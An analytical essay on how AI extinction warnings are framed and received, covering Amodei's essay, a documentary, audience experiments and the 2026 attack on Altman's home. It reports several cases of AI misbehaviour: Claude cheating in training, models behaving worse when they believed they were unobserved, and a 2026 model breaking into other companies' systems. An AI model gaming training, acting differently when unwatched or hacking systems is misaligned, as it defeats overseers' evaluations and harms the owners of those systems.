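Narayanan and Kapoor depart from the comic frame mainly by setting the catastrophe aside. In O'Leary's comic apocalypse, people still face a disaster they might avert. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in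 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. The chance of nuclear war can't be settled by measurement in this way.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, objects to this category, particularly to giving the risks in it a low priority. The objection is a good one, because the definition requires only that research could settle the question, regardless of how large the danger is or whether the answer will come in time. Astronomers could wait for better measurements of YR4 because the possible impact was seven years away.

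The essay's forecast of slow change also looks weaker now. It described AI's effect on real-world software engineering as apparently modest, but by late 2026 METR had found that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that progress in AI methods matters little until people deploy the results. That answer is strong for hospitals and courts, which adopt new tools cautiously, but weaker for dangers that arise inside the laboratory. The models that broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026 were being tested at the time.

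Their 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is less relaxed. It argues that unless policymakers "get their act together" and invest in resilience, events will force them into harsher and less effective measures. The sequel sets no deadline, but it still gives an ultimatum, which Foust and Murphy advised communicators to avoid.

### A rite of passage

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks AI this capable could be only a year or two away. He warns that the geniuses might turn on humanity, help a disturbed loner make a biological weapon, serve a dictator, or take most people's jobs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario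 Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei nevertheless rejects "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. He presents this history as his impression and doesn't test it. He considers misalignment a real danger but thinks theory alone doesn't show that it is probable, and he believes humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

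He includes his own company among those who make mistakes, as a critic in Burke's comic tradition should, and gives an example of an error that was recognized and corrected. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude, its AI model, in settings where it could cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it was a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the training.

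Another of Amodei's examples weakens an argument made by Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that an AI that took instructions dangerously literally would fail in small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. But Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of its safety tests as tests, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered it so that it believed it was not being evaluated. Narayanan and Kapoor know that models can deceive, and call this an engineering problem that AI itself can help to solve. They may be right, but until someone solves it, good behavior in small tasks is weaker evidence of safety than they suppose.

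Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first in responsibility for the danger that someone will use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI and other undemocratic countries with large data centers. He puts AI companies next, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He asks governments to keep advanced chips from China and to pass laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI developers to disclose how they handle risks but exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He asks citizens, more vaguely, to understand the danger and persuade others that it matters.

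The essay becomes tragic when it discusses whether to build powerful AI at all. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and thinks its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps once they had learned to control fire. He thinks people can survive powerful AI but cannot choose whether to have it, while Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view of superintelligence on both points. Treating the technology as inevitable is convenient for Amodei, because his own company decides every day to keep building it, but he could still be right. By September he had joined Altman and Musk in calling for AI development to slow down, which suggests that the choice was more open than he had written in January.

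Amodei can also be unfair to opponents. He likens selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. This caricatures the case for selling chips, although he does answer one of the arguments for it in a footnote. Although he objects to quasi-religious talk, he ends on a cosmic scale. He imagines the same test taking place on thousands of worlds, where each species either builds a beautiful society or succumbs to "slavery and destruction", and he closes with the sentence "We have no time to lose."

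### A father's film

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival the day after Amodei's essay came out. Its directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, were both expecting children while they made it. Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Roher interviewed more than 40 experts, whom the team chose after preliminary conversations with about 140. The interviewees included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

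The film makes no forecast of its own. One interviewee warns, "This is the last mistake humans will ever get to make", and another says there has never been a better time to have a child. In *Movie Review*, Mowshowitz admires the film and says that Roher becomes frightened, looks for people who will make him optimistic, lets them fool him somewhat, and then listens to people who worry about more ordinary harms. Roher calls the project a sort of "first date" with AI in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*.

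Roher's confusion is the funniest part of the film and the part that best fits the comic frame. He doesn't claim to see further than the audience, and viewers can learn from his mistakes without feeling lectured. But the comic frame requires a critic to say what the mistake is, and the film tends not to. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* praises it for trying to start a conversation more than to draw conclusions. Others disliked the same quality. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* argues that the film gave in to people who predict catastrophe. Improve the News' *The AI Doc*, which summarizes opinions from several sides, reports the complaint that Roher asked industry leaders easy questions and put the rival camps in separate chapters instead of making them confront each other. Both complaints could be justified, because an interviewer who seldom pushes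 back will let through exaggerations of every kind.

The directors blame no one in particular and end the film by asking what we are all going to do. One summary in Improve the News says the film calls viewers toward regulation and collective action. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and appears in the film, told the Associated Press he hoped it would be like *An Inconvenient Truth* for AI. It made about $1.3 million at the box office, so few people can have seen it in a theater.

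The film's consolation comes from Roher's family. In Hershberg's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, Roher says that he broke down on camera at the thought of bringing a son into such a world, and that his parents reminded him there had always been some threat of apocalypse. The Nazis deported his grandfather to Auschwitz at 14. He was the only one of his family to survive, and he started a new one in Canada. Roher's wife says in the film, "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." That is a good reason to have a child in a dangerous time, but not a reason to think humanity would survive a dangerous AI, because the grandfather could start again only because he survived, and extinction would leave no survivors.

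### Outrage at a company that knows the risk

The rhetorical scholar Herbert Simons, whom Schraufnagel quotes, argued in 2009 that there must be something beyond the comic frame's "humble irony", the attitude Burke's comic critics take toward their own faults. He called for "warrantable outrage". Schraufnagel also cites the Burke scholar William Rueckert, who thought comedy lets people contemplate their need for order "with neo-stoic resignation". If Rueckert is right, comedy can produce some of the resignation that Foust and Murphy blamed on tragedy.

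The comic frame is hard to apply to a company that builds what it calls dangerous. Anthropic is the obvious example, since Amodei and Hubinger have both given numerical estimates of the danger. A comic critic would look for the company's error, perhaps too much faith in its own carefulness. But the company announced the risk itself, and most of the people who would suffer never agreed to it. If the managers of a chemical plant told the neighbors that a tank had a one-in-ten chance of exploding and then kept filling it, few of the neighbors would want to hear the decision explained as a mistake.

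Amodei's best defense is much the same as Musk's, that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent without Anthropic. People should be glad the company exists if its safety research lowers that chance to 9 percent, but outraged if its competition speeds up other developers and raises it to 11 percent. An outsider can't easily tell which is true. Every developer can also use the same defense, and if all of them do, nobody is accountable for the race they are running together.

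Defenders of the comic frame can reply that it allows anger. Desilet and Appel point out that Burke condemned wrongdoing. They think he never adequately explained how this fitted his comic attitude, though they find an implicit answer in his work. One way to reconcile condemnation with the comic attitude is to separate anger at what someone does from victimage, in which people expect things to come right once the culprit is gone. The neighbors can demand that the managers drain the tank, and stop being angry when they do. A critic of Anthropic can likewise say what it should stop doing, and hold its rivals to the same standard. Amodei himself accuses some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" about the sexualization of children by their models, and proposes legislation as the remedy.

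This reply shows that outrage and comedy can coexist, but Simons still has a point. A critic using the comic frame is supposed to judge people charitably, but the frame includes no rule for when to stop. The critic has to decide that from evidence of what those people knew and what else they could have done.

### Waiting for more evidence

Being charitable takes time, and some people profit from the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and Amodei wants limited rules "while we learn" whether stronger ones are justified. A company selling AI in the meantime has little reason to speed up that learning.

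Foust and Murphy worried about this kind of excuse. Borrowing a phrase from another scholar of environmental communication, they wrote that the comic frame should be "charitable, but not gullible". They also warned that comedy may unite people by appealing to values that already serve the powerful. Their example was the economic thinking that excuses exploitation of the earth. A friendly campaign might not challenge that thinking.

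They did not say how a charitable person avoids being gullible. One answer is to decide in advance what evidence would end the waiting. Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be necessary, but says it would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He sets no threshold for that evidence there. Anthropic's later definition of "dramatic acceleration" was an improvement because outsiders could argue about whether the company had met it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring how quickly people adopt AI for tasks where errors have serious consequences.

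Their title could also help people who want delay for its own sake. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harm AI does now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The reviewer expects people to misinterpret "normal" in constructive ways, but a lobbyist who opposes every AI law could misinterpret it to justify delay.

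There can be good reasons to wait, though. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly drawn lines in its voluntary safety rules that seemed important at first but later looked silly. Bad rules waste effort and can turn people against better ones. But a government can usually repeal a bad rule, so the case for waiting depends largely on whether people could also recover from waiting too long.

### Error without a second chance

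In a comic story, someone must survive to correct the mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors from a first failure with superintelligence. Amodei is less certain but has a similar worry. He thinks there are probably a vast number of hidden traps in training, "some of which may only be evident when it is too late."

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the premise. They expect people to learn to make AI safe as they did with cars, whose manufacturers did not consider safety their job in the early decades. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because engineers could only gradually let them onto real roads. If organizations keep adopting AI this way, with several layers of defense around it, people could probably recover from a single failure. Whether organizations will do so depends on the machines and institutions involved, and can't be settled by the choice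 of frame.

Even if the warners are right, the comic frame can still fit the danger if people recognize their mistake before the disaster, because then they have to correct only a plan. The people of Nineveh did this when they repented before the forty days were up. Small failures can help, as when the breakouts of 2026 led companies to pause some evaluations. On this view, even the warning that "everyone dies" fits the comic frame as long as people can still decide not to build what would kill them.

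Small failures may teach the wrong lessons. Amodei thinks hidden traps are especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than humans, since it can then do far more, including hiding what it does. Tests on weaker systems can therefore be informative, but they may not show whether more powerful systems will be safe.

Comic humility can therefore lead someone to support a measure as severe as Yudkowsky and Soares's ban without thinking anybody wicked. If everyone has blind spots, a plan that works only if nobody makes a serious mistake is a bad plan. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 1 percent chance of an error from which nobody recovers. Over 50 generations, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. Learning from lesser mistakes would reduce that figure only if those mistakes resembled the fatal one.

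The best reply is that a ban might also be an irreversible mistake. Amodei fears a totalitarian state that uses AI to make escape impossible, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few developers concentrates power. A critic who takes both dangers seriously should prefer reversible measures. By that standard, a halt with an expiry date is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion to promote competition by releasing open models. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a halt is easier for a government to reverse. The halt loses this advantage if it lasts for decades and the inspectors refuse to give up their powers.

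## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to audiences

Defenders and critics of extinction warnings both make claims about audiences. Lennard thinks talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, while Soares reports that frank conversations go better than cautious ones. Since 2024, several research groups have tested warnings on members of the public. None set out to compare Burke's tragic and comic frames, so their results bear on the theory only indirectly.

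### The distraction hypothesis

The largest study tested Lennard's complaint. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 1,500 participants in Britain and 9,300 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

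The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, raising the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. The study's best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing (69 across the three experiments). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

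These results make it unlikely that reading about extinction causes a large, immediate drop in a person's concern about bias or lost jobs, though a small drop is still possible. The control group read nothing, so some of the rise in concern may come from reading any alarming news about AI.

The results are also weak evidence about institutions. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Critics who say that extinction has crowded out other subjects in Congress could be right even if no voter has become less worried about deepfakes. To show it, they would need evidence from hearings, budgets and news coverage.

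Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, which distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear, and questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone.

### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to get people to act as well as worry, and that campaigns should start with harms closer to people's daily lives. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public engagement with AI risks, and the others for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously and want rules that would reduce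 it. But Seismic had published a report on public worries about jobs and relationships before they ran their message test, so the result suited a case they were already making.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey that tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions displayed four messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. According to the paper's summary, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

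This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but it can't show whether any of the messages works. One theme would finish first and another last whether all 18 messages would move people to sign a petition or none would. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, which people often do badly. And with only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can give a whole theme a low score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

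The claim that extinction warnings "have not produced sustained mobilization" rests on Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. These data are decent evidence of what drew public curiosity, but they don't show what would have happened without the warnings, and people can join a campaign without searching for either phrase.

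Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure by three psychological tendencies: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. The first is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raised belief in the danger, because people defending themselves against thoughts of death should have rejected the headlines. The third explains more, including an apparent exception that the paper discusses in a footnote. The 1983 television film *The Day After* made Americans more worried about nuclear war, but its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so the danger was more familiar to them.

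A British trial with a better method produced a similar ranking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes an experiment that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

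The index probably shows relative standing, since its top item scores exactly 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. The post doesn't report how many signatures came from people who had read about extinction, which would be the most useful number. It does compare two campaigns outside the survey. About 300 people joined the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while a petition against a data center in a Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the people in that town could see exactly what they were stopping.

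### Messengers, evidence and remedies

Other researchers have varied who gives the warning. In July 2026 Engagious, a message-testing firm, played a script about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

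In a second round in August, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of one of that summer's breakouts, in which an OpenAI model hacked into others' systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The catastrophe had sounded like speculation in July, but in August it seemed plausible to conservatives as well. In O'Leary's terms, the first script relied on authority and the second on a sign that anybody could understand. The comparison is loose because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood, and its summary gives no scores.

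Experts appear harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI experts one of four readings: a sober essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts shifted slightly toward concern, but the change was too small to establish an effect. With fewer than 30 people per reading, the survey could have detected only a large difference between the effects of Russell's style and Aschenbrenner's.

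*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People answered before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk and joined a longer discussion, in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51 to 57 percent, though most people's answers didn't change. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

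One of the two researchers was the speaker, there was no control group, and people who attend a talk with that title are unusual. The wording of the question is more interesting for the theory, because it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The question therefore measured belief only in the conditional claim in the book's title. Someone could leave the talk more certain that unimpeded companies will kill everyone and also more confident that governments will impede them, and Kestin and Soares asked no question that would have detected the second change.

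Counterarguments may matter more with a general audience. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Katja Grace, 2024) describes a casual survey of Americans by the research group AI Impacts. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that people who saw only arguments for danger raised their estimates by an average of 1.3 percent. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a shift of a point or two means little.

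One experiment compared frightening, hopeful and mixed messages about AI catastrophe with a control. The frightening messages raised people's sense of danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while the hopeful ones most increased support for regulation, partly by persuading people that it would work. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), from Blue Rose Research, a partisan source, draws on survey tests of more than 1,000 political videos. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics.

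The sample script in the Blue Rose slides forecasts that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It blames corporations and billionaires, tells viewers that "what happens next is a choice", and promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing. This is melodrama as Schwarze described it, with a guilty villain and an undecided outcome. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors new technology, calls the forecast false and accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation". The slides give only limited evidence of the script's effect on viewers, because they report votes rather than worry about AI and don't show what the script would achieve without its villains or without its promises.

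| Study | Participants | What differed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Headlines on extinction, present harms or benefits, or none | Beliefs about risks | More belief in catastrophe, no consistent loss of concern about present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 messages on six themes | Which messages people thought would move them to act | Jobs first, extinction last |
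| Social Change Lab, in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | 3,467 in the UK | The harm people read about | Willingness to act, and a real petition | Environment 100, jobs 58, extinction 14 |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups in the US | Executives' warnings or a real incident | Reactions to a script | Executives persuaded liberals, the incident persuaded both |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Three warnings or a neutral article | Agreement with nine statements | Slight shift, inconclusive |
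| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Before and after | Estimated risk and priority | Up six points, most among newcomers |
| AI Impacts, in PulseAugur | About 570 in the US | With or without counterarguments | Estimated risk | Up 1.3 percent without them, more falls than rises with them |
| Blue Rose Research | Viewers of over 1,000 videos | Topic of the video | Support for Democrats | AI populism did best |

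### Resignation, dismissal and coalitions

The theory predicts that people who accept a tragic warning will do less. Extinction's low score in the Social Change Lab trial may reflect resignation, meaning that readers believed the warning and thought nothing would help. But some readers may not have believed it, and others may have believed it but not known whom to write to. To tell these groups apart, a researcher would have to report whether the same people believed the warning, whether they thought action would help, and whether they acted. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first experiment to support and sign a petition, but the main text of their article gives only the results on beliefs.

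Extinction headlines and Soares's talk made people believe more in the danger on average, so warnings did not generally lead people to dismiss it. Researchers have hardly tested whether warnings lead people to dismiss the speaker. The closest evidence comes from the conservatives in July, who heard the executives' fears as scaremongering. They may have distrusted those three men in particular, since the same audience took the danger seriously once the script gave them an incident to judge for themselves.

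People can reject extinction warnings without thinking the speaker is a crank. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The most common reason, which 36 percent mentioned, was that other problems such as climate change mattered more. About 23 percent said that extinction wasn't credible.

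The evidence on coalitions gives more support to the comic side. In Engagious's first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted the specific measures. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares want. The firm also tested a techno-optimist script, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and prosperity.

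So people can agree on what to do about AI while disagreeing about whether it might kill them. Similarly, General Shanahan endorsed a book whose forecast he doubted. It's unclear whether the comic frame produced the agreement, because Engagious didn't offer the same six policies after a tragic script, and sensible-sounding measures might be popular after any script or none.

### Concern without action

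Changing people's minds and getting them to act may be largely separate tasks. The best evidence comes from an experiment on other topics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked with 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking about the petition made people more likely to sign it, by 19.7 percentage points in the second of the two studies, compared with chatting about something neutral.

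The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few versions the study could have missed a moderate correlation. In the second study, giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. It still raised signing by about 16 points, compared with about 21 for helping people plan when and how they would act. Signing a petition takes little effort, but the results still cast doubt on treating a rise in concern as a step toward a movement.

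Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 700 people who don't worry about AI and 300 who do. A frightening article persuades 100 of the unworried, but new converts seldom act, and only two of them sign a petition. A leaflet giving the time and place of a council meeting changes nobody's mind, but 30 of the 300 attend. An opinion poll would show an effect from the article and none from the leaflet, even though the leaflet led more people to act.

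Efficacy is another part of the explanation. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) summarizes climate research that found distress tends to move people to act when they have a target and some prospect of success, and to make them withdraw when action seems futile. Opponents of a data center can target a specific site and the permit it needs, whereas someone who believes an extinction warning may have no comparable target.

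Finally, someone whose concern about extinction rises from two to three on a five-point scale may still worry more about existing problems, such as paying the rent.

### One exposure and years of debate

Most of these experiments measured people's responses minutes after they had read or heard a message once. In ordinary life, the same people would have skipped it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, since they paid participants to have the conversation.

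Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments about a year after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so many people in their control group had probably already seen headlines about extinction. The experiment measured the effect of reading five more. We can't add up that effect over repeated exposures. If each set of headlines raised a reader's answer by a quarter of a point, sixteen sets would raise it from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top, but many people have seen more than sixteen and remain unmoved.

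The effects also fade, some faster than others. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an early and informal test, gave readers different essays on AI risk and questioned them again a month later. By then, one essay had lost an unusually large part of its effect. Outside a survey, audiences also hear from opponents, and if the AI Impacts result is right, hearing both sides can cancel the effect or reverse it.

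The theory's most important claims concern slow changes of this kind. An experiment on the Millerites in the spring of 1844 would have found them extremely active, but evangelicals withdrew from politics decades after the Great Disappointment. An audience might respond well to its first extinction warning and give up after its twentieth, or stop listening when a predicted date passes. Events can also affect audiences in ways that messages can't, as Engagious found between July and August.

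### A direct test of the frames

A researcher could test the frames with four versions of one warning. All four would have the same speaker, the same account of how AI might kill everyone, the same proposed treaty, and the same probability of extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence. The overall probability of extinction can't be the same in all four, because a version that tells a story with a fixed end presents that end as more likely by definition.

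The versions would differ in how they treat time and evil:

| | Developers are guilty | Developers are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **The end is fixed** | They knew the danger and chose profit, and no treaty will come in time | They trusted their own carefulness, and no treaty will come in time |
| **The end is open** | They knew the danger and chose profit, but a treaty could still stop them | They trusted their own carefulness, but a treaty could still stop them |

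The top left version is the tragic frame, the bottom left is melodrama, and the bottom right is the comic frame. A fifth group would read something unrelated. Afterwards, the researcher would ask everyone whether people could still prevent the disaster and whether the developers were wicked or mistaken, to check that readers had understood their version as intended.

Each prediction needs its own measure. To measure resignation, the researcher would let participants sign a real petition and donate part of their payment, and would ask whether they thought either would help. To measure dismissal, participants would rate the speaker's honesty and judgment separately from the danger. To test for victimage, they could divide a sum between a fund for prosecuting AI executives and one for testing AI systems. To test for division and coalitions, the researcher would compare support for the treaty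 between conservatives and liberals, and between people who already feared AI and people who didn't.

The researcher has to measure that fear before participants read the warning. Comparing only people who believed the warning afterwards would be unfair, because the versions might have convinced different sorts of people. Among people who were already afraid, resignation would show up as fewer signatures after a fixed ending than after an open one.

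The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30 percent of people sign after an open ending and 25 percent after a fixed one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, each side needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

people, or about 2,500 in all, besides the control group. Detecting a five-point difference between conservatives and liberals in the size of that effect would take about four times as many. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000, so this is feasible.

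The researcher could get closer to real debate by sending half the participants a new warning in the same frame every week for two months, letting some of them read a rebuttal, and questioning everyone again after six months. Campaign groups could run a cheaper version by randomly assigning people on their mailing lists to receive different e-mails and recording who comes to a meeting. Most people on those lists are already worried, so they are a good sample for studying resignation but a poor one for studying dismissal.

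## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the charge that warnings cause violence

Experiments show how a typical reader responds to a warning about AI, but none is large enough to find the one reader in ten million whom a warning might lead to do harm. This worry became concrete in April 2026, when prosecutors say a young man who feared human extinction tried to kill Sam Altman.

### What prosecutors allege

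Before dawn on April 10, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was injured. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where guards said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which includes an FBI agent's sworn statement, he was carrying a three-part document. The first part said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, the second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

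Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. They said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) that they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. San Francisco's district attorney added the most serious charges in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (SF District Attorney, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on May 5, and the state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life (Newsday, 2026).

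The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes the attack to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to win a billionaire's support. An FBI official had called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right, because people in a psychotic state can still make plans.

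Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and that the defense was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet decided whether the prosecutors' account was true.

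The suspect feared that AI would cause human extinction, but his state of mind on the morning of the attack is harder to establish. He posted online as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that his tone hardened. He called the course of AI "a race to the grave", and in the months before the attack he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

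### Abrams's argument

Jordyn Abrams studies terrorism at George Washington University's Program on Extremism. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts, and that some become more willing to commit them. She writes that in the last days "traditional ethical rules no longer apply". If everyone is about to die, a believer may think that one killing matters little compared with the lives it might save.

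Abrams mostly criticizes the heads of technology companies, including Altman and Musk, rather than campaigners. She wants these executives to be open about the risks, but with facts and without "doomerism". Her model is Amodei's call for sober discussion, although the essay it comes from also warns that AI might turn on humanity, which shows how hard her advice is to follow. A company that believed AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone could hardly say so without frightening people, even if it spoke calmly and supported the claim well.

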